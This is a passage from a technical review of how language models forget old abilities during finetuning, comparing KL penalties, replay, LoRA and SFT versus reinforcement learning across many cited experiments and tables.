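The tilting formula extends easily to many rounds. Suppose a developer replaces the reference with the latest model after each round and keeps the same reward. Each round multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by the same factor, so after k rounds

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp( k · r(y) / β ).

As Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, this is the optimum of one run with a penalty of β/k. Five rounds at β = 1 allow as much change as a single round at 0.2. In the earlier example, the correct answer started at 10 percent:

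| Round | Correct answer | KL from previous round (nats) | KL from original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.08 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.04 | 1.96 |

No round moves the model more than about 0.12 nats, and the five moves sum to 0.42. The divergence from the original is nearly five times that sum, which is possible because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. A developer who tracks only the divergence from the current reference would see that number fall after round three while the model kept moving away from its starting point.

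A fixed reference would have held the answer at 23 percent in every round, which would have prevented the drift but also, in this case, most of the improvement. The formula treats a correct answer and a highly rewarded error the same way, so how much resetting the reference helps depends on how good the reward is.

Rewards may also change between rounds, particularly if the model judges its own work. The exponents then add up, so persistent errors matter far more than random ones. At β = 1, if the judge overrates one kind of answer by 0.1 in every round, the odds of that kind of answer grow by a factor of about 22,000 over 100 rounds. If the errors are the same size but random in direction, the odds typically rise or fall by a factor of only about 2.7.

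The equivalence assumes that every round reaches its optimum. Ackermann and colleagues found that real runs with resets achieved a higher true reward than the equivalence predicts, so it doesn't fully describe what resets do.

Resets also weaken the guarantee for old tasks. If performance on those tasks can drop by up to 0.05 each round relative to the one before, it can fall to zero in twenty rounds. To keep the total drop within 0.05 over 100 rounds, each round can contribute only 0.0005. Because of the square root in Luo and colleagues' theorem, the permitted divergence per round then shrinks by a factor of 10,000, to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per token.

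Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove one result that holds for an unlimited number of steps. In their setup, a student model learns from a teacher, which is a running average of the student's recent versions with an added pull towards a fixed expert demonstration. The guarantee holds only if that pull is above zero. Both models then converge to the mix of behaviours in the demonstration, and the total pressure on a correct old component stays finite.

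The proof requires small steps and a starting point near the demonstration. The student also ends up exactly as far from the ideal as the demonstration is. A model that writes its own demonstrations has no fixed demonstration from outside to learn from, unless the developer keeps one.

### Replay over many rounds

The amount of training that replay adds depends on how the developer divides it between old tasks. Suppose each round adds one task with 10,000 new examples, and the developer always replays 2,000 old ones, split evenly between the old tasks. Every round then trains on 12,000 examples, but each old task gets 200 of the replayed examples after ten tasks and only 20 after a hundred, so it is less protected against forgetting.

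Alternatively, the developer can replay a fixed number of examples from each earlier task, say 500. In round 100, that means replaying 49,500 examples from 99 earlier tasks, almost five times the new data. Over all 100 rounds, the developer trains on about 2.5 million replayed examples and 1 million new ones. The replay total grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Sharing examples between tasks could reduce the total, but only if the tasks have something in common.

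Self-generated replay removes the storage problem, but the developer must choose which earlier model to sample from. If the developer always uses the latest copy, the identity from Marek and colleagues makes this equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model is reset every round. The original behaviour could then fade, as repeated application of the two-behaviour result shows. If half of each round's data is new and half comes from the latest model, the original share halves each round and is about 3 percent after five rounds. Sampling from the original model avoids this, but its text contains nothing the model learned later. To protect both the original behaviour and later learning, a developer has to keep several old models or a growing store of text.

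Replay can't increase a model's storage capacity either. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer holds 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, so a billion-parameter model can hold at most about 500 megabytes. Once the model is full, it has to overwrite something to learn more, whatever the training objective, so continued learning without forgetting would eventually require a larger model.

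It is harder to determine in theory whether small losses compound. If they do, the 1 percent loss per round assumed earlier leaves 37 percent of an ability after 100 rounds, and keeping 90 percent would require losing only about 0.1 percent per round. Constant replay of real old data gives some reason to expect better, because in the two-behaviour model the old behaviour's share settles at the replay fraction. That argument fails when the replay budget is spread over more and more tasks, or when each model learns from samples generated by the previous one.

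## Experiments on a single round of finetuning

In theory, replay protects whatever the replayed text covers, while a KL penalty computed on new prompts guarantees little about behavior on other prompts. Experiments support the first claim fairly well. The penalty prevents much more forgetting than the theory guarantees on some tasks, but on others it almost completely stops the model from learning.

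### Both remedies in one experiment

In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) tested replay and the penalty separately and together. They finetuned Qwen 2.5 Instruct, a family of open chat models from Alibaba, at four sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model on 1,000 examples of one of five writing tasks: simplifying a text, replying to someone in a given emotional state, guessing the question behind an answer, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, or writing a headline. They ran every combination with seven random seeds.

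They trained with LoRA, as Drayson did. For each frozen weight matrix W, LoRA's added weights form two thin matrices, A and B:

new matrix = W + A · B.

They used a rank of 32, so a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 needs about 262,000 new numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the original. They added these low-rank matrices to only part of the model, so the trainable weights came to less than half a percent of its size.

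Alibaba has not released Qwen's pretraining data, so the group replayed passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. A replay rate of 1X means one replayed passage for every new example. The KL penalty is KL(finetuned ‖ original), computed on the new task's examples.

Forgetting is the fall in the average score on six benchmarks, which cover knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, coding and instruction following. Learning is the rise in BERTScore, which measures how close a response is in meaning to a reference answer. Every model had a BERTScore of about 81 before training. The table gives forgetting and learning in points, averaged over the four model sizes.

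| Replay | β | Forgetting | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 1X | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| none | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| none | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| none | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1X | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 3X | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 3X | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

Without a remedy, the damage was severe for such a small amount of training. The largest model fell from 68.3 to 47.4, slightly below the smallest model's score before finetuning.

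Replay at 1X reduced forgetting by about two thirds with almost no loss of learning. More replay helped little. Forgetting was still 4.6 points at 3X and 4.9 at 7X. A weak divergence penalty nearly halved forgetting, and a stronger one almost eliminated it but reduced learning by more than a quarter.

The two remedies also worked well together. Alone, replay at 1X left 35 percent of the forgetting, and the divergence penalty with a β of 0.001 left 55 percent. If their effects were independent, the combination would leave 19 percent, or 2.9 points, and the measured figure was 2.8 points. One would expect this if the two remedies act on different text.

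Replay takes more computation than the divergence penalty. It roughly doubles the training computation at 1X and quadruples it at 3X. The penalty needs an extra pass through the original model, but with LoRA the original weights are already in memory, so the program only has to leave out the added matrices for that pass.

The penalty's success is surprising because it was applied only to the new task's examples. It probably worked because these tasks are ordinary requests in English, much like the benchmarks. A change that makes a model answer everything like a headline writer also affects its answers to the headline prompts, so the penalty discourages it. We can't tell from the six benchmarks whether the penalty also protected abilities further from the new tasks, such as Qwen's Chinese.

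### When the penalty blocks the new task

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, tried the penalty on a task that required much larger changes to the model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 40 million tokens of Korean text without replay. They measured learning by how much the model's loss on Korean fell, and forgetting by how much its loss on English and code rose. The table compares several remedies with ordinary training.

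| Remedy | Forgetting removed | Learning lost |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 96.5% | 95.3% |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 96.4% | 98.0% |
| Equal springs on all weights, λ = 30 | 29.3% | 4.4% |
| Equal springs on all weights, λ = 100 | 64.3% | 15.4% |
| Much lower learning rate | 98.8% | 53.8% |

The KL penalty prevented forgetting by preventing nearly all change. It had a similar effect on a second model, OLMo-2-1B, where it removed 87 percent of the forgetting and 95 percent of the learning.

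To get better at Korean, a model has to change its predictions on Korean text, and those are the predictions that the penalty holds in place. Suppose the original model gives some Korean word a probability of 0.1 where the training data calls for 0.6. If the penalty puts the original model first, the best compromise is

(0.6 + β · 0.1) / (1 + β).

The probability rises only halfway, to 0.35, at β = 1 and stays at about 0.105 at β = 100. No value of β allows the full change on Korean while holding English fixed, because the calculation does not include English.

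The same formula gives 0.55 at β = 0.1, about nine tenths of the full change, yet the real model kept only a twentieth of its learning. The effective penalty was probably far stronger than its nominal value, as would happen, for example, if the code summed the divergence over all tokens but averaged the main loss. Han and colleagues also tried no β below 0.1. Riemer and colleagues lost most of the learning at 0.1 too, and got their best results at 0.001. A much weaker penalty might therefore have done better on Korean, although the two terms would still conflict.

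### Forgetting in the output layer

Han and colleagues also traced much of the forgetting to the model's output embeddings. Each token in a language model's vocabulary has an output embedding, a list of numbers that the model combines with the text so far to score that token as the next one. Many English tokens almost never occur in Korean text, so nearly every training step lowers their scores a little, and these decreases add up.

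Adam, the usual optimisation algorithm, turns these tiny pushes into large movements. For a steady gradient g, it moves a weight at each step by roughly

learning rate × |g| / (|g| + ε).

A gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ moves the weight by 83 percent of the learning rate when ε is the standard 10⁻⁸, but by 0.05 percent when ε is 10⁻⁴.

The group raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone. Across seven models of up to 12 billion parameters, this removed 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting, usually without reducing learning. But on one model, the change helped little in two of six runs, which also learned less. On Qwen, replaying 1 percent of data similar to the old data removed 28 percent of the forgetting, the change to ε removed about 70 percent, and both together removed 80 percent.

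The fix depends on the new data having an unfamiliar vocabulary. When the group trained on English instructions, the fix removed only 6 to 15 percent of the forgetting, and most of the forgetting came from other parts of the network. Repairs after training also failed. Reversing the shared movement of the unused embeddings recovered less than 5 percent of what the models had lost, because other weights had already adjusted to that movement. A developer who trains in many rounds would therefore have to apply the fix in every round.

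### What text to replay

Marek and colleagues placed the KL penalty on replayed text, where the model's predictions should stay the same. They pretrained a model with 205 million parameters on educational web pages and then finetuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With a penalty weight of 10, the model still learned the mathematics and forgot very little. Text sampled from the model worked about as well as real pretraining text. The ordinary next-token loss on replayed text did slightly worse than the KL penalty.

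The choice of loss mattered more for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, which the group finetuned on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Meta has not released Llama's pretraining data either, so the group tried two substitutes, text that Llama generated itself and pretraining data from Olmo 3. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either substitute, but the next-token loss on the Olmo 3 data caused more forgetting than using no remedy.

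Marek and colleagues suggest that the next-token loss trains Llama on another new kind of text, while the KL penalty only discourages changes in its predictions. *Replay on Demand* gives a mathematical version of this argument. After pretraining, the average loss on a model's own pretraining data is close to a minimum, so small changes in the weights barely lower it and replay mostly pulls the model back. The model is not at a minimum on substitute data, so it can lower its replay loss by learning that data, which may take it further from where it started.

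This makes the success of OpenWebText in the Qwen experiments look puzzling, since Riemer and colleagues also used the next-token loss. The small scale of training may explain it. With 1,000 new examples per task, the models saw little replayed text and had little opportunity to adapt to it. There was also far more forgetting to prevent, so an imperfect substitute could still help.

The two groups disagree more directly about self-generated replay. Riemer and colleagues tried it but could not generate examples varied enough to make a meaningful difference. Marek and colleagues gave Llama only the marker that opens a document, and the first three samples were the start of a report on a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. The prompting may explain the disagreement, because a chat model given ordinary prompts tends to produce chat answers, which cover much less of what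 it learned in pretraining. The lower noise of the KL penalty may also have helped. No experiment has yet compared the two approaches on the same model.

The amount of forgetting measured also depends on the test. Average loss and multiple-choice tests mostly reflect widely used knowledge, which even a modest sample of text will cover. Facts about individual people are harder to cover, and in the biography experiments by Wang and colleagues, self-generated replay failed to preserve a large share of them.

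Replay can also save training time. A low learning rate reduces forgetting without any old data, but Marek and colleagues found that training then takes proportionally more steps, about ten times as many at a tenth of the rate. When they switched the training of 6-million-parameter models from English to Spanish, replay let them use a high learning rate with little forgetting, so training finished much sooner.

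### How much replay is enough

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, concluded that 1 percent is often enough. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, then finetuned them on twelve kinds of text, including emails, code and scientific papers. The finetuning sets had between 300,000 and 30 million tokens, and pretraining text made up 0 to 5 percent of the mixture. From 1,500 runs they derived a formula for the rise in pretraining loss:

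rise = A · Dᵇ / ((1 + B·p) · N)ᵃ + E.

N is the number of parameters, D the number of unique finetuning tokens, and p the replay share. The group fitted the other constants separately for each kind of text.

In this formula, replay has the same effect on forgetting as making the model 1 + B·p times larger. For scientific papers B is 544, so 1 percent replay is equivalent to making the model 6.4 times larger. With 30 million tokens of papers, the formula gives a rise of 0.62 nats for the smallest model without replay, 0.16 with 1 percent and 0.05 with 5 percent. For the largest model, 1 percent replay cuts the rise from 0.05 to 0.01. These figures leave out the constant E, about 0.06 nats, which replay does not remove. The group attributes E to restarting training at a higher learning rate than pretraining ended with.

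B is 287 for Wikipedia, which resembles the pretraining data, but 9,135 for a set of generated mathematics problems that differ from it. Replay therefore helps most with the kinds of text that would otherwise cause the most forgetting.

Bethune and colleagues arrived at the 1 percent rule under favourable conditions. They had the real pretraining data, used small finetuning sets and stopped each run when the model predicted the new text best. They also found that when the stock of replay text was small, the model saw the same passages many times in long runs, began to memorise them and forgot more of the rest.

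Larger training runs have needed more replay. *Replay on Demand* tests training on about 12 billion tokens of legal or German text. For Qwen3.5-35B on German, a replay share of 32 percent cut the rise in loss on general text from 0.48 to 0.03 nats, but only halved the drop in benchmark scores, from 9.1 to 4.4 points. The replayed text was a substitute for Qwen's own pretraining data, and the loss was low partly because the model had learned the substitute. Nemotron-30B replayed text of the kind it had been pretrained on. Its scores also fell about half as much with replay, although its loss improved by less. Each of these figures comes from a single run, but the gap between loss and benchmark results suggests that loss on replayed text can make retention look better than it is.

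A fixed share may also be wasteful, because a model has nothing to relearn at the start of training. *Replay on Demand* proposes adjusting the share during training. At each step, a program scores a pool of new and old passages, and the model trains on the higher-scoring half. The score of a new passage is the gap between the current model's loss and that of a specialist trained only on the new data. The score of an old passage is the rise in its loss since training began. Replay started at zero and reached 19 to 32 percent of each batch by the end. On legal text, a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model trained this way learned as much as with a constant 10 percent share, and its loss on general text rose by 0.07 nats instead of 0.13. The developer has to train the specialist first, but it can be a smaller model.

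Replay can also help a model learn the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. With the best share of replayed data, the models learned as much as they would have without replay from up to 1.87 times as much new data. The gain was smallest for code, at 1.09 times. In Llama 3.1 8B, replay raised accuracy on web navigation by up to 4.5 points and on questions in Basque by up to 2 points.

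Kotha and Liang suggest that replay stabilises the first steps of finetuning and keeps a model from memorising a small dataset. The benefit largely disappeared when pretraining had already included most of the new material. Some replay may therefore be worthwhile for a developer with little data in a field that pretraining barely covered, even if forgetting is not a concern.

### Whether LoRA reduces forgetting

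The 15-point losses in the Qwen experiments all occurred under LoRA, which is reputed to limit forgetting because it trains so few weights. LoRA's matrices can still change the output of every layer they are added to.

Part of LoRA's reputation comes from a 2024 study by Dan Biderman and colleagues, which found that LoRA learns less than full finetuning and forgets less. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduces this pattern when each method uses the learning rate at which it learns best. But full finetuning also forgets less at a lower learning rate, and after a search over rates it beat LoRA on learning and forgetting together. In the mathematics experiment by Marek and colleagues, LoRA learned less than full finetuning and forgot more.

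Other comparisons of LoRA and full finetuning give mixed results. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports about equal forgetting with the two methods, perhaps because the models could already translate and needed to change little. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on several tasks in turn. Forgetting was 0.6 percent with LoRA and 19.9 percent with full finetuning, but final average accuracy was also lower with LoRA, at 59.5 percent compared with 64.5 percent. LoRA is still a reasonable choice among lightweight methods. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares six of them, and LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in nine of twelve settings.

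Some of LoRA's protection may come from the weights it usually leaves frozen. In the Korean experiment, Han and colleagues kept the output layer frozen, as is standard with LoRA, and measured 0.12 nats of forgetting. When they trained that layer too, forgetting rose to 2.82 nats. But freezing the output layer was not enough on its own. When they froze it in another model and trained without LoRA at the same high learning rate, forgetting reached 5.1 nats.

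### Model size and spare capacity

In the Qwen experiments, larger models forgot more. Without a remedy, scores fell by 9.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 20.9 at 14 billion. Larger models started with higher scores, but the drop also grew as a share of the starting score, from 19 to 31 percent. Bethune and colleagues found that larger models forgot less, as did Marek and colleagues when they compared models with the same pretraining loss.

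The experiments differ in ways that could explain this disagreement. Riemer and colleagues chose their learning rate on the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for every size, and larger models often need a lower one. They also measured benchmark scores in chat models, where a change in the style of answers can lower the score, while the other two groups measured loss in models without chat training.

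Increasing model size may also only delay forgetting. In the Korean experiments, forgetting fell from 0.66 nats in a 410-million-parameter model to 0.10 in one with 12 billion, but every model was trained on the same 40 million tokens, so the largest had far less new text per parameter. In longer runs by Han and colleagues, forgetting rose between 40 million and 160 million tokens, from 0.24 to 0.31 nats in a 6.9-billion-parameter model and from 0.04 to 0.08 in the largest.

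A model's spare capacity sets a firmer limit on how much it can learn without forgetting. Marek and colleagues pretrained two models with 6 million parameters, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, and then finetuned both on Spanish with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The lightly trained model improved its Spanish without losing English, while the heavily trained one could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Under a strong penalty, models close to capacity failed to reach the target for Spanish even after 100 passes through the data.

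Developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run. These models may have little room for new knowledge, no matter how good the replay is. But limited capacity doesn't explain the Qwen results. If the four models saw similar amounts of pretraining text, the smallest would have been closest to its capacity, yet it forgot the least.

### After the first round

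A second round of finetuning also needs to preserve the skill learned in the first. If one of the Qwen models learned to write headlines and then to simplify text, neither replaying OpenWebText nor penalizing divergence from the original Qwen would specifically protect its headline writing.

The amount of new data also keeps growing. In the formula from Bethune and colleagues, when the new data is scientific papers, each tenfold increase doubles the main part of the forgetting at any fixed replay share. The group fitted the formula to single runs of at most 30 million tokens, so it may not hold over many rounds. But a replay share that looks ample in a short run could become too small. *SuRe* (2025) reports that, on a sequence of tasks, final accuracy with simple random replay fell from 71.0 to 66.3 percent as replay dropped from one old example for every two new ones to one for every sixteen.

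A single round of finetuning can hide the fact that a model is using up its capacity. A model with spare capacity can learn the first new subject without forgetting anything, but its scores don't show how much capacity is left for the tenth.

Most of these experiments also end before the finetuned model has to learn another task. As an exception, Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million parameters to add numbers, reverse their digits, sort their digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Before each new task, they froze a copy of the model and sampled exercises from it to replay, and by the end the model had kept all four skills. The exercises were short and followed a fixed format, so the copies could reproduce the old training data almost perfectly. A general-purpose model cannot do that for everything it knows, and they note that longer sequences of tasks may also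 erode the ability to learn.

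## Whether drift from the starting model predicts forgetting

In the Qwen experiments, a KL penalty computed only on new prompts protected other abilities much better than theory guarantees. That would make sense if a model's drift on the new task predicts how much its other abilities suffer. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed that a finetuned model forgets more when its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, is larger. They also argued that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT because it drifts less. Other groups have also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but they disagree about the cause, and the KL relation has looked weaker in later tests.

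### SFT and reinforcement learning at equal performance

A method that learns little will usually forget little, so a fair comparison needs models that have learned the new task equally well. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. The SFT examples for maths and chemistry came from larger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. GRPO used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty.

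The group repeated the training under many settings, and the values they list allow 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for GRPO. For each method, they then found the best score on old abilities at each level of new-task performance. They measured old abilities with six benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and coding.

The old scores barely moved as the new one rose with GRPO, but they fell with SFT, most sharply in maths, where even small gains in the new score came with large drops in the old ones. A robot-control model with 7 billion parameters behaved similarly when trained to pick up a can and tested on opening and closing drawers.

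### The search for a predictor

The group needed hundreds of runs to find out what determines forgetting, so they used a small image network. They first trained it to classify clothes and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They then trained it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. The network answers with a digit, and any even digit is correct for an even image, so very different networks can all have perfect accuracy.

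Clothing accuracy fell along the same curve for SFT and GRPO when plotted against KL(original ‖ finetuned) on the digit images. A quadratic fit explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Reversing the KL divergence gave an R² of 0.93. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well, with an R² of 0.34 to 0.58 depending on the measure, and changes in internal activations reached about 0.55. In the language models, the R² for KL was 0.71.

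To check whether drift causes forgetting or only correlates with it, the group ran an "oracle" test in which they chose training labels to keep drift as small as possible. For each image, they took the original network's probabilities, removed the wrong labels and scaled up the rest.

Suppose the original model gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.12 and each odd label 0.08. For an even image, the oracle gives each even label 0.2, so its KL divergence from the original is 0.51 nats, with the new distribution as the first argument. A network that answers "0" to every even image is also perfectly accurate on those images, but its divergence is 2.12 nats. SFT on the oracle labels preserved more clothing accuracy than GRPO did. Off-policy training can therefore cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning, at least in this small network, if its labels stay close to the model's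 existing outputs.

### A harder version of the oracle test

Nobody can list every correct response to a prompt, but a developer can instead sample from the original model and discard the wrong answers. The remaining responses follow the oracle distribution for each prompt.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) used this method as a baseline, which they call Self-SFT, and found that it led to a lot of forgetting. When they used it to train Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model's average score on other tasks fell by 34.6 points. The drop was 28.9 points with SFT on a larger model's responses and only 0.3 with GRPO.

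The likely reason is that the model moved away from the distribution behind its data, which can happen even when the data itself is low-drift. The Self-SFT model drifted by 39 nats on the new task, compared with 4 for GRPO. The Self-SFT model trained for two epochs at a high learning rate on at most five responses per prompt, so it could memorise those responses. Memorisation was less of a risk for the image network because it had only ten possible labels.

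### Why on-policy updates stay small

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model produces. If a response has a probability of one in a million, it will almost never appear among 64 samples, so training can't push the model towards it. SFT raises the probability of whatever is in the data, however unlikely it was under the model.

There is also a mathematical reason. The gradient of log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples, so only differences in reward can move the model in a consistent direction. If the model always answers a prompt correctly, its rewards on that prompt don't differ. SFT would keep training on the prompt until the model also matched the wording of the example.

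Shenfeld and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised version of reinforcement learning with two alternating steps. The first keeps only correct samples, which gives the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the current policy. The second fits the policy to that distribution. This process leads to the perfectly accurate policy with the lowest KL(new policy ‖ original policy). As β approaches zero, the exponential tilting formula gives the same policy.

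The proof requires a family of policies that neural networks do not generally form, as the group acknowledges, and an almost exact fit at each update. Ordinary gradient steps can depart from this path. If a model stores a separate score for each response, the expected gradient for a response's score is

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

The more likely of two correct responses at the start gains probability faster, whereas the accurate policy closest to the starting model would keep their ratio fixed. In the extreme, this leads towards entropy collapse.

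The group compared four training methods on the chemistry task to test the role of sampling. GRPO and a simpler method that trains only on the model's own correct answers both drifted little and forgot little. SFT and SimPO, which learns from pairs of correct and incorrect responses, used data from outside the model, and both drifted and forgot more. Learning from mistakes therefore does not explain why the first two methods preserved old skills.

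### The case for on-policy data

Chen and colleagues also attribute reduced forgetting to on-policy data, but not to low KL. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the gain on the trained task, followed by the average drop on other tasks, including maths and safety. A negative drop is an improvement.

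| Model and task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

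REINFORCE is an older algorithm that does not compare a response with others from its group. It usually learned less than GRPO but also forgot little, so comparing responses can't be the main source of protection against forgetting. The KL penalty can't be either, because GRPO had similar results with β at 0.05 and with no penalty, except when Llama models trained on IFEval. SFT also forgot little or nothing when the current model wrote new responses at the start of each epoch.

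The group explains the pattern with a simulation that Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan later developed into their two-behaviour analysis. KL-regularised reinforcement learning puts the model first in the divergence, so the model can fit one peak of the target and miss the others. This "mode-seeking" method might seem more likely to lose old behaviour than SFT, which puts the target first.

In a simulation where the model is a single bell curve, supervised finetuning (SFT) forgets slightly less than reinforcement learning. To gain 0.9 in overlap with the new behaviour, SFT loses 0.64 of its overlap with the old one and reinforcement learning loses 0.70. But if the model starts with two bell curves, one of them already on the old behaviour, SFT loses 0.12 and reinforcement learning almost nothing, because it can move the second curve towards the new target. That curve starts 3 units from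 the target. When it starts 4 to 6 units away, reinforcement learning begins to forget too. The simulation therefore gives less reason to expect reinforcement learning to avoid forgetting on tasks unlike anything the model can already do.

### The case for smaller updates

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give another cause in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes images as well as text, on seven tasks in turn. Accuracy on each task ended an average of 10.4 points below its best level with SFT and 2.3 points below with GRPO. By their theorem, the expected disturbance to old tasks from a reinforcement learning update is roughly that of an SFT update multiplied by the variance of the reward, which is at most a quarter for rewards between 0 and 1.

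This is unlikely to be the main explanation. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels the variance factor whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. Training with RLOO, a similar method without that division, caused 2.1 points of forgetting, almost the same as GRPO.

SFT also used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's, and it learned some tasks much better. On questions about pathology images, where the original model scored 21.8 percent, SFT ended at 62.2 percent and GRPO at 41.3 percent. The difference in forgetting may partly come from how much each method learned.

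### How much depends on the learning rate

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) show in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* how much learning rate and batch size can affect forgetting. They revisited the Llama 3.1 8B run on MMLU, the most severe case of SFT forgetting in *Retaining by Doing*. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's gain and lost essentially nothing on other tasks. On a tool-use task with Qwen 2.5 7B, a similar change reduced the gain on the new task by 1.03 points and the loss on old tasks by 9.27 points.

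On-policy data is therefore not necessary for retention, though it can make retention easier. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation finetuning, an on-policy method in which the model writes a response and learns from a copy of itself that has seen the example answer. Self-distillation worked across a wider range of learning rates. On bar exam questions, it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 to forgetting, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. On chemistry and tool use, well-tuned SFT was about as good.

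These results don't overturn the comparison in *RL's Razor*, which used a smaller model and already included a range of learning rates. They are also compatible with the KL relation, because gentler SFT may cause less forgetting by causing less drift. Joshi and colleagues found no warning signs of forgetting in the size of the weight changes or the loss on the new task, but they do not report trying KL divergence.

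The source of the SFT examples also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two models trained on responses from Qwen3-32B. Forgetting was much less widespread in Qwen3-14B, which is from the same family, than in Google's Gemma-3-12B. Qwen3-14B also outscored the models trained with reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test outside the training task. Much of SFT's apparent weakness may come from training a model to imitate an unfamiliar style.

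### Where the KL relation breaks down

Chen and colleagues measured KL divergence on the new task for their two smallest models. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, so a straight line would account for about 27 percent of the variation in forgetting. The table gives the KL divergence in nats and the drop in points for Llama-3.2-1B.

| Training task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
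| IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |

GRPO always drifted least and forgot least. Drift predicts forgetting much less reliably when comparing the two forms of SFT. Across three tasks and two models, the form that drifted further forgot less in four of the six cases.

Values from different tasks aren't comparable either. SFT on IFEval drifted by 61 nats and lost 26 points, while GRPO on Countdown drifted by 71 nats and lost nothing. These values are large enough to suggest that the group summed the divergence over whole responses, in which case it would also depend on response length. A developer therefore could not set one safe KL limit for every task.

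One reason for the mismatch is that a single KL figure combines harmless and harmful changes. Suppose a model's output is split evenly between two behaviours that never overlap. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that the total divergence is the divergence between the old and new shares, plus the divergence within each behaviour weighted by its original share. If only the second behaviour changes, by 4 nats, the total is 2 nats even though the first behaviour is intact. If the first behaviour's share falls from 50 to 10 percent and nothing else changes, the total is only 0.51 nats, although the model has lost most of that behaviour.

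*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct counterexample. It trained Qwen 2.5 3B on science questions with SFT and then continued with reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model had a larger KL divergence from the original than it had after SFT, but it kept more of its old skills. It also retained about 68 percent of the attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens) that the original had relied on for the science questions, compared with 52 percent after SFT. The experiment covers one small model, and the two methods had different starting points because reinforcement learning followed SFT.

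### From predicting forgetting to preventing it

Even if KL predicts forgetting, penalising KL may not prevent it. Most of the evidence for the relation comes from comparing runs with different learning rates, batch sizes and training methods. A high learning rate can raise KL on the new task and separately damage weights that matter only to old tasks. A KL penalty would then reduce KL without necessarily reducing the damage.

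The oracle test is better evidence because it changed the drift itself, but it did so by changing the training labels, in a small network with ten possible answers. No language model run in *RL's Razor* used a KL penalty, so the results don't show what effect a penalty would have had.

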